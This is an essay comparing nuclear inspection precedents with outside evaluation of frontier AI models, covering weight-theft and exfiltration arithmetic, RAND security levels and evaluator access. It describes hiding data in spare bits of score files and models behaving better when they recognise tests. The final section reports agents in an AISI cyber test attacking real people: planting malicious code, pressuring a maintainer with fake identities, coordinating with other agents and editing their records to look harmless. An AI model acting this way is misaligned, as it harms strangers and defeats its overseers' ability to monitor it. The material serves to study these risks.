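At 4% enrichment, a thief would have to move nearly two tonnes of uranium out of the plant to get a significant quantity (75 kg of uranium-235). Highly enriched uranium is much easier to carry, since 25 kg of uranium-235 metal would fill about a litre and a half, and lead would hide most of its radiation. Even then, a theft would leave the plant with less uranium, and the owner could in principle get it back.

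The theft of a design leaves no gap in the material accounts, but the thief still has to buy parts, train engineers and build a plant, which gives other governments years to notice.

### Khan and Schaab

A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked from 1972 to 1975 for a Dutch engineering firm that was a subcontractor of Urenco's Dutch partner. In 1974 he spent about two weeks at the Almelo plant translating secret German documents on newer centrifuges. He returned to Pakistan in December 1975 with designs and the names of suppliers. A Dutch court convicted him in his absence in 1983, but an appeal court overturned the verdict on a procedural point.

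Even with Khan running the project, Pakistan did not make weapon-grade uranium until the early 1980s, and it apparently still needed foreign parts long afterwards. Arms Control Wonk (2006) relays a report by the journalist Mark Hibbs that a Dutch businessman, Henk Slebos, shipped 10,000 blanks for centrifuge bearings to an institute in Rawalpindi in 2001. Slebos also reportedly sent steel balls that matched a Urenco design. A Dutch court convicted him of illegally exporting other goods to Pakistan but acquitted him on the charge about the blanks.

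Khan's network later sold Urenco-derived technology to other countries. Libya ordered parts for 10,000 machines, which began to arrive in large quantities in December 2002, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *The spread of nuclear know-how*. In 2003 a German ship carrying nuclear equipment to Libya was stopped on the way, and Libya named its suppliers and gave up its programme, according to DW's *German on Trial for Role in Global Nuclear Mafia*. Libya had the design but still needed shiploads of parts, and one of those shipments exposed the project.

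Karl-Heinz Schaab, the German whose arrest in Brazil came up in the dispute over Resende, had worked on composite materials at MAN, a company that developed centrifuges for Urenco. In *Personal Reflections on Cooperation with Iraq in the 1980s*, Schaab (2001) says he worked there from 1970 to 1982. In early 1989 a former colleague told him about a centrifuge project in Baghdad, and Schaab later supplied Iraq with rotors and secret blueprints.

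A German court convicted him in 1993 of illegally exporting the rotors, a minor offence, according to Case Studies of Illicit Procurement Networks' *Iraq's Acquisition of Gas Centrifuge Technology*. The authorities reopened the investigation only in late 1995, after receiving new information, and a court eventually convicted him of treason. The rotors probably got him into trouble first partly because they had to cross a border.

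The blueprints did not give Iraq a working plant either. Iraq could not immediately make rotors from maraging steel, a very strong alloy, so a German company agreed to supply about 50. Case Studies of Illicit Procurement Networks reports that the company could not meet the specifications, which delayed the programme. Iraq also needed foreign machine tools for its most precise parts, and German authorities confiscated a shipment of them in 1990.

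Neither Khan nor Schaab was an inspector. IAEA inspectors see far less of a centrifuge than either man did, so these cases provide little evidence about the risk from inspectors. The cases are a better warning about evaluators with access like an employee's. Khan worked for an outside firm, and a translation job took him well beyond his usual duties. Schaab had left MAN about seven years before he became involved in Iraq's project. An evaluator would also work for another organisation and would eventually leave with whatever they remembered.

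### What a thief needs to run stolen weights

To run a stolen model, a thief needs enough computer memory to hold it. The weights of a model with one trillion parameters, each stored in one byte, would fill one terabyte. The thief would need at least 13 AI chips with 80 GB of memory each, plus some memory for the text the model is working on. If the chips rented for $3 an hour each, two ordinary servers with 16 chips in total would cost about $1,150 a day.

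The thief also needs software that fits the model's architecture. Free software can run many large models, but an unusual design might take skilled engineers some time to work out. This is a much smaller obstacle than building a centrifuge plant. The work also looks like ordinary computing and doesn't require large orders for parts, such as thousands of bearings.

The amount of hardware a thief needs depends mainly on the purpose. A group that wants help with a biological weapon may need only one copy of the model, while a rival that wants to automate AI research would want thousands of copies running at once. At 13 chips each, 10,000 copies would take 130,000 chips, which only a large company or a government is likely to have. Thiergart and colleagues regard a company close to fully automated AI research as a primary case for SL5, so the thieves they worry about most are also the most likely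 to have enough chips.

Stolen weights probably lose their value faster than a stolen centrifuge design. Urenco's designs from the 1970s were still useful thirty years later, while a leading AI model may have a better successor within months. But a model that can help someone make a weapon can still do so after its developer has replaced it. Once a copy is public, as happened with LLaMA and the leaked Mistral model, nobody can recall it.

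### How long copying takes

Stealing one terabyte of model weights over a connection that carries one gigabit a second would take about 2.2 hours. If the developer limits all outgoing data to 1 GB a day, the same theft would take 1,000 days.

The thief may not need the full terabyte. RAND warns that a model often still works well with 4 bits per weight, half the size assumed here. Many models also consist of partly separate "experts", and a quarter of the weights might be enough for some dangerous abilities. The table also includes the limit RAND suggests for SL4, about 5% of the weights' size per year, or 50 GB for this model.

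| What the thief copies | Size | At 1 gigabit a second | At 1 GB a day | At 50 GB a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All weights, one byte each | 1 TB | 2.2 hours | 1,000 days | 20 years |
| All weights, 4 bits each | 500 GB | 1.1 hours | 500 days | 10 years |
| A quarter of the 4-bit weights | 125 GB | 17 minutes | 125 days | 2.5 years |

These times assume that the thief uses the whole allowance every day and that nobody notices. Legitimate output would use some of the allowance, so a real theft would take longer. Better compression would shorten the theft, so RAND advises developers to set limits as if the weights were at least ten times smaller than they are.

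The calculation also assumes that everything leaves through the limited connection. A memory card the size of a fingernail can hold a terabyte, so a limit on the network achieves little unless guards also keep such devices out. For SL5, RAND proposes that no more than 50 GB a month leave the isolated network by any route, including drives and paper. At that rate, the full terabyte would take 20 months to leave, but the smallest version in the table would take only two and a half. RAND would also require several people to review and approve whatever leaves.

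The experts RAND interviewed argued heatedly about output limits. Some thought them extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought them ineffective and very disruptive. Thiergart and colleagues make a hardware limit central to their design but have not settled on a figure. They acknowledge that the limit works only if the model is much larger than the output people legitimately need. If a small model became dangerous, developers would need another method.

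A size limit is also weak protection against a thief who trains an imitation on the model's answers. One gigabyte of plain text holds about a million answers of 150 words each, so a limit that delays the theft of weights for years could still let out a million answers in a day. The imitation would usually be weaker than the original, and training it costs money. RAND's main defences are limiting the number of queries and monitoring for suspicious patterns, but the monitoring might also flag an honest evaluator who sends thousands of strange questions.

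Nor does the limit protect know-how, which RAND describes as spread across code, documents and people.

### What SL4 leaves open to visitors

RAND's controls for SL4 prohibit third parties from ever accessing the weights or the protected area around them. Read literally, this rule bars a company from giving an evaluator a copy of the weights or letting one study the model's internals on its premises. A company could try to get around the rule by treating evaluators as staff, but RAND does not discuss that option.

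Evaluators could still use the model from outside. At SL4, every connection to the protected area passes through special hardware that accepts only simple requests. It lets people send prompts and, if the developer considers it necessary, retrain the model. That would allow most black-box testing and some grey-box testing.

For SL4, RAND suggests that developers add small random changes to a model's outputs, including the probabilities it gives to words, to make the model harder to copy. These changes would make grey-box results less precise. An evaluator who uses the probabilities to look for an answer that occurs once in 1,000 attempts would need to know how large the changes were.

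### What SL5 leaves open

RAND's SL5 includes all the SL4 controls, so it also bans third parties. Thiergart and colleagues' draft has no such ban. It allows people below the highest vetting level, including suppliers, to enter under escort, and the company logs what they do. The draft covers only measures that take years to prepare, so a later version could still add a ban. It was last updated in June 2026 and is still version 0.1.

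The draft's network has no connection to the internet, so evaluators could not test a model inside it from their own offices, which is how most of them worked in 2025. But the network may extend to other sites over encrypted links, so an evaluator could question a model in a distant data centre from a secure room in San Francisco. The room would need the same physical protection as the data centre, including two interlocking doors at the entrance, no wireless devices and, as a rule, no windows.

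Retraining and the study of internals happen in the weight enclave, the draft's most isolated zone, and only answers and small amounts of other data leave it. A limit of 1 GB a day hardly affects evaluators who read answers, but it restricts those who study internal states. If a model has 100 layers and each produces 10,000 two-byte numbers for every token (a piece of text slightly shorter than a word), that is 2 MB per token, so the daily limit would cover only 500 tokens, or about 375 words. Evaluators would have to analyse such data inside the enclave and take out only the results.

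Working in the enclave would be slow. Thiergart and colleagues prohibit interactive coding there and require all code to be tested and digitally signed before it runs. Researchers who study a model's internals usually choose each experiment after seeing the result of the last. If each approval took a day, an evaluator with 20 working days would get at most 20 attempts.

Screening could also hold up evaluators' test questions. The draft treats attempts to get round a model's safeguards as hostile content, and requires the company to screen all outside data for it. Flagged material is quarantined for human reviewers to decide on. Many safety tests consist of such attempts. The company could exempt test questions, but its staff might then see them before the model received them, and the evaluator would lose the element of surprise.

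To save bandwidth, Thiergart and colleagues suggest removing the model's written reasoning from its answers before they leave the enclave. Evaluators often need that reasoning even for black-box tests, so they would have to ask for it to be left in the answers or read it inside the enclave.

| Form of outside access | SL4 (RAND) | SL5 (2026 draft) |
|---|---|---|
| A copy of the weights at the evaluator's site | No | Only if that site meets the same standard |
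| Prompts over the internet | Yes, through a restricted connection | No |
| Prompts from a secure room | Yes | Yes |
| Retraining the model | Only through a fixed interface | Yes, with approved code |
| Studying internals | No | Yes, with approved code and an escort or top-level vetting |
| Taking away large amounts of internal data | No | No |

RAND describes another design for SL5, which would keep the weights in a sealed, tamper-proof device. The device would answer prompts and allow limited retraining but could never output the weights. Nobody had built one when RAND wrote in 2024. The device would have to restrict how evaluators score the model during retraining, because someone who can choose any scoring formula and read the results can use those results to work out the weights. The fullest white-box access that Charnock and colleagues propose includes retraining the model towards any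 goal the evaluators choose, which this restriction would rule out.

### Vetting and the two-person rule

The SL5 draft requires at least two authorised people to be present in a protected area at all times. Sensitive operations on the weights also need approval from two people, at least one of them a custodian (someone with the highest vetting level). If a foreign intelligence service had recruited one in 100 of the authorised people, about one in 10,000 randomly chosen pairs would consist of two recruits. The real risk is higher, since a recruited employee might distract or deceive a loyal partner.

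The rule also means that company staff will probably watch an evaluator work. IAEA inspectors accept escorts too, but an escort at an enrichment plant sees an inspector swab a pipe, while company staff could see which weakness the evaluator was looking for.

The SL5 Task Force's *Personnel Screening*, part of the June update, offers two ways to vet people for unescorted access. One relies on government investigators, which would give the strongest assurance but might require new laws. The other is a private system companies could run. At its highest level, the company interviews the person and their references, and repeats the screening every 13 months.

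The private system would be an awkward fit for outside evaluators. From the middle level up, it restricts second jobs and requires people to report foreign contacts, and at the top level it also limits what they may do after leaving. An evaluator who tests models for several competing companies might be unable to accept those terms. The company would also decide who passed, giving it much the same power over evaluators that a state has over IAEA inspectors through its veto.

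Government vetting would take some of that power away from the company, but it could exclude most foreigners. The March draft lists the screening of non-US citizens as an open question. Staff of the UK's AI Security Institute, who have tested more leading models than almost anyone outside the companies, could be limited to escorted visits or to sending prompts from a secure room.

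## What an evaluator has to learn about a model

An evaluator who has been vetted and admitted to the secure room still has to decide what to ask the model and how to judge its answers. Nuclear inspectors seldom have to make such decisions, because a treaty usually specifies in advance what they should check and how to judge what they find.

Fujimoto and Benz (2026) argue in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that nuclear verification works because trained experts can check physical measurements against objective standards. Their example is the neutron detector that helped inspectors under the INF Treaty tell a permitted SS-25 missile from a banned SS-20. The two missiles looked alike, but the SS-20 carried three warheads and the SS-25 one, so their neutrons formed different patterns. AI evaluators have no similar measurements to check against an objective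 standard.

| What the check relies on | SS-20 or SS-25 | Dangerous capability in an AI model |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed question | Is this the banned missile? | Could this model help someone cause serious harm? |
| A known physical signature | The neutrons from three warheads or one | None; results depend on how testers question the model |
| A reference object | A known missile of each type | No model that everyone accepts as safe |
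| An independent instrument | A detector the inspectors brought | Software, usually on the developer's machines |

Some nuclear checks also lack these advantages. When the IAEA looks for undeclared activities, it can't know in advance what it will find or where. Baker notes that the agency's older system repeatedly failed to detect secret facilities. Evaluating a model for dangerous abilities is more like that search than like counting warheads.

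### No agreed question or pass mark

A chemical weapons inspector who finds sarin has found a violation, because sarin has no civilian use. AI chips, however, can train either a medical model or a cyberweapon. Andersson Sundén and colleagues therefore expect AI inspectors to ask "is this capability dangerous?", whereas arms inspectors often only had to ask whether a substance was present. Models raise the same difficulty, since knowledge of how viruses spread can help someone make vaccines or start an epidemic.

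Suppose a model correctly answers 70% of a set of questions about laboratory problems. Whether that is dangerous depends on how well an attacker could do without the model, what else the attacker would need, and how well the company's filters work. AI evaluators have no accepted figure to plan around. IAEA inspectors can work out how many cylinders to measure because governments accept the agency's significant quantity, even though that figure is also somewhat arbitrary.

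Governments have only begun to agree on evaluation methods. Testing bodies from nine countries and the European Union, including the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), completed their first guidance on best practice in July 2026, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). They were still discussing how to evaluate agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), published that October, says that best practice could later inform formal technical standards.

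The result of a test also depends on the tester's skill. Charnock and colleagues point out that nobody can efficiently cover all of a model's possible inputs by sending prompts. The software around a model can also greatly change what it achieves, even if the weights stay the same. Evaluators therefore need to try something, study the result and try again, sometimes after retraining the model, whereas an inspector at an enrichment plant can plan most of a visit beforehand. A failed attempt to get a working cyberattack from a model is much weaker evidence of what the model can do than a successful attempt.

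The nearest thing to a reference object is an older model. If a new model does no better on dangerous tasks than one that millions of people have used for a year without serious harm, that is reassuring. But developers release new models because they are more capable, so evaluators will usually find a difference, and someone must then judge whether it matters. An inspector comparing a warhead with a template only has to find out whether they match.

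Models can also behave differently when they recognise that they are being tested. Charnock and colleagues mention that Apollo Research raised this concern about Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had low rates of deception in tests but might have recognised them as tests. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of ordinary runs, but recognises 80% of tests and always behaves well in those. Evaluators would see misbehaviour in only 2% of their runs. In 50 runs, they would have a 64% chance of seeing it at least once, compared with 99% if the model never recognised tests. More runs would make the estimate more precise, but it would still be a fifth of the true rate.

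Evaluators with white-box access could look for signs of this inside the model. Fujimoto and Benz doubt that such methods are mature enough to produce evidence that AI experts would generally accept as conclusive. An inspector's neutron count is useful in a dispute between governments because physicists on both sides would interpret it the same way.

### Checking that it is the right model

Even a good test is of little use if the company releases a different model from the one tested. Charnock and colleagues warn that a model may change so much during a 20-day evaluation that the results no longer apply to the released version. A company could also deliberately submit a less dangerous version for testing, much as a host might present a fake warhead for inspection.

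A cryptographic hash could help an evaluator check that the company deploys the same model it submitted for testing. A hash is a short number, typically 32 bytes, calculated from a file, and changing a single weight would produce a completely different hash. The company could give the evaluator the hash before the test without revealing anything useful about the weights. The evaluator could then recalculate it from the file on the test machine, and later from the files on the servers that customers use.

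The last step is the difficult one. A popular model may run on thousands of machines, and the evaluator would have to trust the software that calculates the hash on each. Companies also compress weights to save money, which changes the hash even when it hardly changes the model's behaviour. And the hash does not cover the filters, tools and standing instructions around the model, any of which could make it more or less dangerous.

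An evaluator could instead ask the tested model and the public one the same thousand questions and compare the answers. This would probably expose a crude substitution, but not a backdoor triggered by one secret phrase, unless one of the questions happened to contain the phrase.

Charnock and colleagues also want evaluators to keep access to a tested version after the company has replaced it. Others could then repeat the test, and the company could not report only its best runs.

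### Running the evaluator's code beside the weights

Evaluators do not need a copy of the weights if their code can run on the developer's machines. A strict version of this arrangement, similar to the information barriers designed for warheads, might work like this:

1. The developer fixes the version of the model and gives the evaluator its hash.
2. The evaluator writes the test, and the developer searches the code for anything that could copy the weights.
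3. The code runs on the developer's machines, where it can question the model or read its internal states.
4. The code writes its results to a file.
5. A reviewer checks the file, and only approved results leave.

The results can be very small. Ten thousand scores of four bytes each take up 40 kilobytes. The raw internal states from one layer of the model for a million tokens, with 16,000 two-byte values per token, would take up 32 gigabytes. Under an output limit of 1 GB a day, the scores would use 0.004% of one day's allowance, and the internal states would use 32 days' allowance.

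The internal states from all the layers of a 100-layer model would take up 3.2 terabytes, more than three times the size of a model with a trillion one-byte weights. A limit on outgoing data loose enough to release them quickly would also let a thief take the weights. Evaluators could instead run a probe on the developer's machines, a small program that would look for patterns, such as those linked to lying, and export one number for each answer.

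A file of scores can hide a message. A whole-number score from 0 to 100 needs only 7 bits, so if each score is stored in four bytes, malicious code could hide data in the other 25 bits. Across 10,000 scores, that adds up to about 31 kilobytes. A thief would need 32 million such files to take a terabyte of weights, but a single file could hold about 5,000 words on how the developer trained the model. The developer could remove most of the spare space by storing each score in one byte.

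### What scores leave out

A low score does not show why the model did badly. The model may have refused, misunderstood the format or had a broken tool. Charnock and colleagues think that full transcripts would help evaluators tell real limits from poor testing. An evaluator who leaves with only the scores can't check the cause or show a colleague an odd answer.

Transcripts of ten thousand 500-word answers would take up about 30 megabytes, or 3% of a 1 GB daily output limit, but one person reading 250 words a minute would need about 333 hours to review them. Some answers might also contain instructions for a weapon, which should not leave the facility even if they reveal no trade secrets. A reasonable compromise would be for evaluators to read the transcripts inside and take out the scores, a written conclusion and a few reviewed extracts.

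The developer has the best opportunity to falsify the scores because it controls the machines. It could load a different model, tell the model that a test was coming, or change the numbers in the file. An evaluator could guard against some of this by also testing an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, on the same machines. If the scores differed from those the evaluator got on its own machines, something would be wrong with the setup. As with the Trilateral Initiative's plutonium detector, though, hidden software could recognise the reference model and produce accurate scores only for that model.

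Secure enclaves could provide stronger evidence, because the hardware can sign a record of which code ran on which file. A zero-knowledge proof could show that a model with a particular hash produced particular answers, without revealing the weights. Neither method can show that the test was a good one. Charnock and colleagues expect that both methods must become more efficient at very large computations before companies can rely on them widely. Current enclaves also require all parties to be online at the same time.

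The reviewer and the evaluator could also mislead the public. The reviewer could withhold unwelcome results by calling them sensitive, so evaluators would need the right to disclose how many results the reviewer had withheld. METR negotiated something similar at Anthropic. An evaluator could exaggerate a danger, and although the company could check the claim against its own logs, outsiders who saw only the scores would not know whom to believe.

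### The dispute over the nuclear comparison

Baker is more optimistic than most about protecting secrets during AI inspections. He considered rules on training AI with very large numbers of specialised chips. Inspectors would verify compliance with them partly through mechanisms built into the chips. He compared each of the main obstacles to such inspections with what governments had managed in nuclear arms control.

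The owners of AI chips might have to reveal where their data centres are, as almost all countries have done for their civil nuclear facilities. The United States and the Soviet Union even told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. Baker roughly calculated that the direct cost of inspecting data centres would be at or below what countries already accept for nuclear safeguards. He suggested dealing with the lack of legal precedents by starting with a limited system and expanding it later. The two superpowers had likewise accepted inspections of intermediate-range missiles before inspections of long-range ones.

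For all this to work, someone would first have to develop chip checks that were secure, affordable and private enough for the chips' owners to accept. Governments would also need an initial system whose gaps they could close quickly once they had the political will. Baker conceded in 2023 that governments were probably less willing to accept costly checks for AI than for nuclear weapons, because AI security was still a fairly low priority.

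Baker makes a good case for inspecting hardware, but it doesn't carry over to evaluating models. For example, he imagines a rule that would stop a training run once the model's offensive cyber abilities reached a certain level, "as measured by some objective benchmark". Inspectors could count chips and check them for tampering, but somebody else would have to supply the benchmark.

Besides dual use, Andersson Sundén and colleagues see two other weaknesses in the comparison. The first is pay. Inspectors at the IAEA and the OPCW earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers who work on frontier AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million. The OPCW also loses experienced people because it limits their service to seven years. Pay is probably the easier problem to solve. A hundred inspectors, about as many as the OPCW has, would cost $100 million a year at $1 million each. Anthropic alone expects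 to invest about twice that a year in embedded evaluation with Accenture.

The chemical weapons inspection rules of 1997 still largely work because the weapons have changed little, but AI abilities change substantially every 6 to 24 months. The committee that negotiated the Additional Protocol took nine months, which was quick for a treaty text, so a list of AI tests could be out of date before governments approved it. A treaty could instead set out how experts choose and revise the tests, though governments might not want to agree to tests they had not seen.

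Andersson Sundén and colleagues, who do not dismiss the nuclear and chemical precedents, want a new inspectorate that would continuously monitor electricity use, chip exports and cloud computing, and send inspectors when the data looked suspicious. Anomalies would trigger some inspections automatically, so no government would have to accuse another. But this design, like Baker's, is better suited to finding a hidden data centre than to determining what a model can do.

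In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) examines which of the IAEA's methods could be useful for governing AI, leaving aside whether the world needs an "IAEA for AI". She assesses how hard 24 methods would be to implement technically, institutionally and politically, and how long each would take, and describes three in detail.

| IAEA method | Possible AI version | Feasibility |
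|---|---|---|
| Database of news, research papers and other public information | A public database on models and computing hardware | High |
| Voluntary reports beyond what a treaty requires | Developers publish more about testing, incidents and computing use | Medium |
| Itemised list of all nuclear material at a plant | Confidential list of all the hardware in a data centre | Low |

The most feasible method is the database, which needs no access and which independent researchers could build without permission from any company or government. The hardware list received a low rating because it would require an international body with the power to demand it, not because chips are hard to count. The IAEA gains much of its confidence by comparing its own findings with what a state declares and with public information. Krawec recommends the same cross-checking for AI, but she also says verification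 only really works against formal benchmarks, which do not yet exist for AI development.

Krawec notes that critics often dismiss an "IAEA for AI" as unworkable, usually citing broad differences in the technology, the role of governments or the means of enforcement. She gives Michael Horowitz as an example, and her references include sceptical articles by Ian Stewart and Christopher Hobbs. Fujimoto and Benz repeat another common objection from Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison, that governments led the development of nuclear weapons while private companies lead in AI. Fujimoto and Benz still use the nuclear comparison because it has the longest record of rival superpowers agreeing on checks.

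Wasil's main concern in *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?* (2024) is enforcement. The IAEA can report a violation to the UN Security Council, but it can't punish anyone. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran weakened badly after the United States left it in 2018. The OPCW suspended some of Syria's rights in 2021, but Russia's support for Syria in the Security Council was an obstacle to stronger penalties. Wasil also notes that the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki had made the nuclear danger obvious before governments founded the IAEA, whereas experts still disagreed about the dangers of advanced AI when he wrote. Even so, he thinks a trusted body can provide valuable evidence, as the IAEA did in Iran.

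Wasil's objections apply to almost any international agreement, and they matter less when a company or its own government has invited the evaluator. The lack of an agreed test is a more serious problem for evaluators, and it would remain even if every company let them in and every government promised to act on their findings.

### When the model itself acts

Unlike a warhead, an AI agent can take actions during a test that its evaluators neither requested nor expected. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes such a case from July 2026. Staff had set seven models a cybersecurity challenge on simulated networks and run it 122 times. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations on the internet.

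Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project, then created fake identities to press the maintainer to approve it, but the maintainer refused. One agent also left public messages with instructions for other agents working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used them. AISI found no resulting harm, but said that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

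The agents acted through internet access that AISI had given them so that they would have the same tools as a human attacker, and they did not break out of their test environment. AISI had also switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the challenge appear impossible to solve by permitted means. The unauthorised actions began on 25 July, and AISI noticed them on 28 July, when general security monitoring picked up data leaving through the Tor anonymity network. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour.

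Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents similar to AISI's, all in tests built by one outside partner. Claude models had instructions saying they were in a simulation without internet access, but the environment was misconfigured and online, and the models broke into real systems. Anthropic missed one of the four incidents in its first search, which covered about 141,000 transcripts. A later search of about 481 million found no more of similar severity.

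Scores alone would not have shown most of this. They would have recorded whether each agent solved the challenge, and an agent that solved it by attacking a stranger might have received full marks. Investigators needed the transcripts, but these contained sensitive information, so AISI and Anthropic let a few researchers at each organisation see the full text and gave a larger group a redacted version (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*). AISI is also sharing the transcripts with METR for an independent review.

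Järviniemi and colleagues wanted to know whether Mythos 5 had mistaken the maintainer for part of the exercise. They restarted it from a summary of its earlier work and added evidence to the summary that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. With 16 such additions, when asked directly, the model usually answered that an attack would harm a real person, but it still continued the attack in every sample. When they also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it continued in 3 of 25 samples.

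An evaluator who only questioned the model would therefore have misjudged how it would act. Six of the seven models in this comparison showed a similar gap between answers and actions. A test site also cannot depend on a model obeying its instructions. AISI (2026) concluded that test environments must prevent harm whether or not models behave as expected. The Australian government's *Securing AI testing environments* (2026) advises against relying only on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards. It recommends that testers rehearse an emergency shutdown and use login details they can quickly revoke.

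AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests after the incident. According to *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), AISI was ready to resume most of its evaluations by 1 October, after tightening internet access, adding live monitoring and changing how it designs tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) notes that internet access is no longer standard in AISI's cyber tests.

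A site built to protect model weights would already block most routes to the internet, but it would need another barrier inside. An agent in a hacking test has to run code, and if that code ran on the machine that held the model's weights, the agent could attack the protections around them. A safer design would put the agent's tools and targets on separate machines and pass only text between those machines and the model. The score file should also be out of the agent's reach. In the AISI incident, when someone publicly challenged the malicious code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless.

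Complete isolation makes the tests less realistic. Insurance Journal's *AI Firms Debate Putting Cyber Tests Online After Model Hacks* (2026) reports that Dan Lahav, chief executive of the AI security company Irregular, argued that evaluators need to get as close as possible to the real threat. He and others suggested that some models may need controlled access to realistic online environments, including the internet.

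Järviniemi and colleagues ran into the problem in their follow-up experiments, which used a simulated internet. They left OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of the main comparison because it recognised the simulation too often for them to trust the results. They also thought that Claude Opus 5.5 might have behaved better than earlier models partly because it more often suspected a test. AISI can still connect a test to the internet if its staff can justify the risk. The network in the SL5 draft has no internet connection, so evaluators working under it would have to build simulations that the tested models would believe were real.
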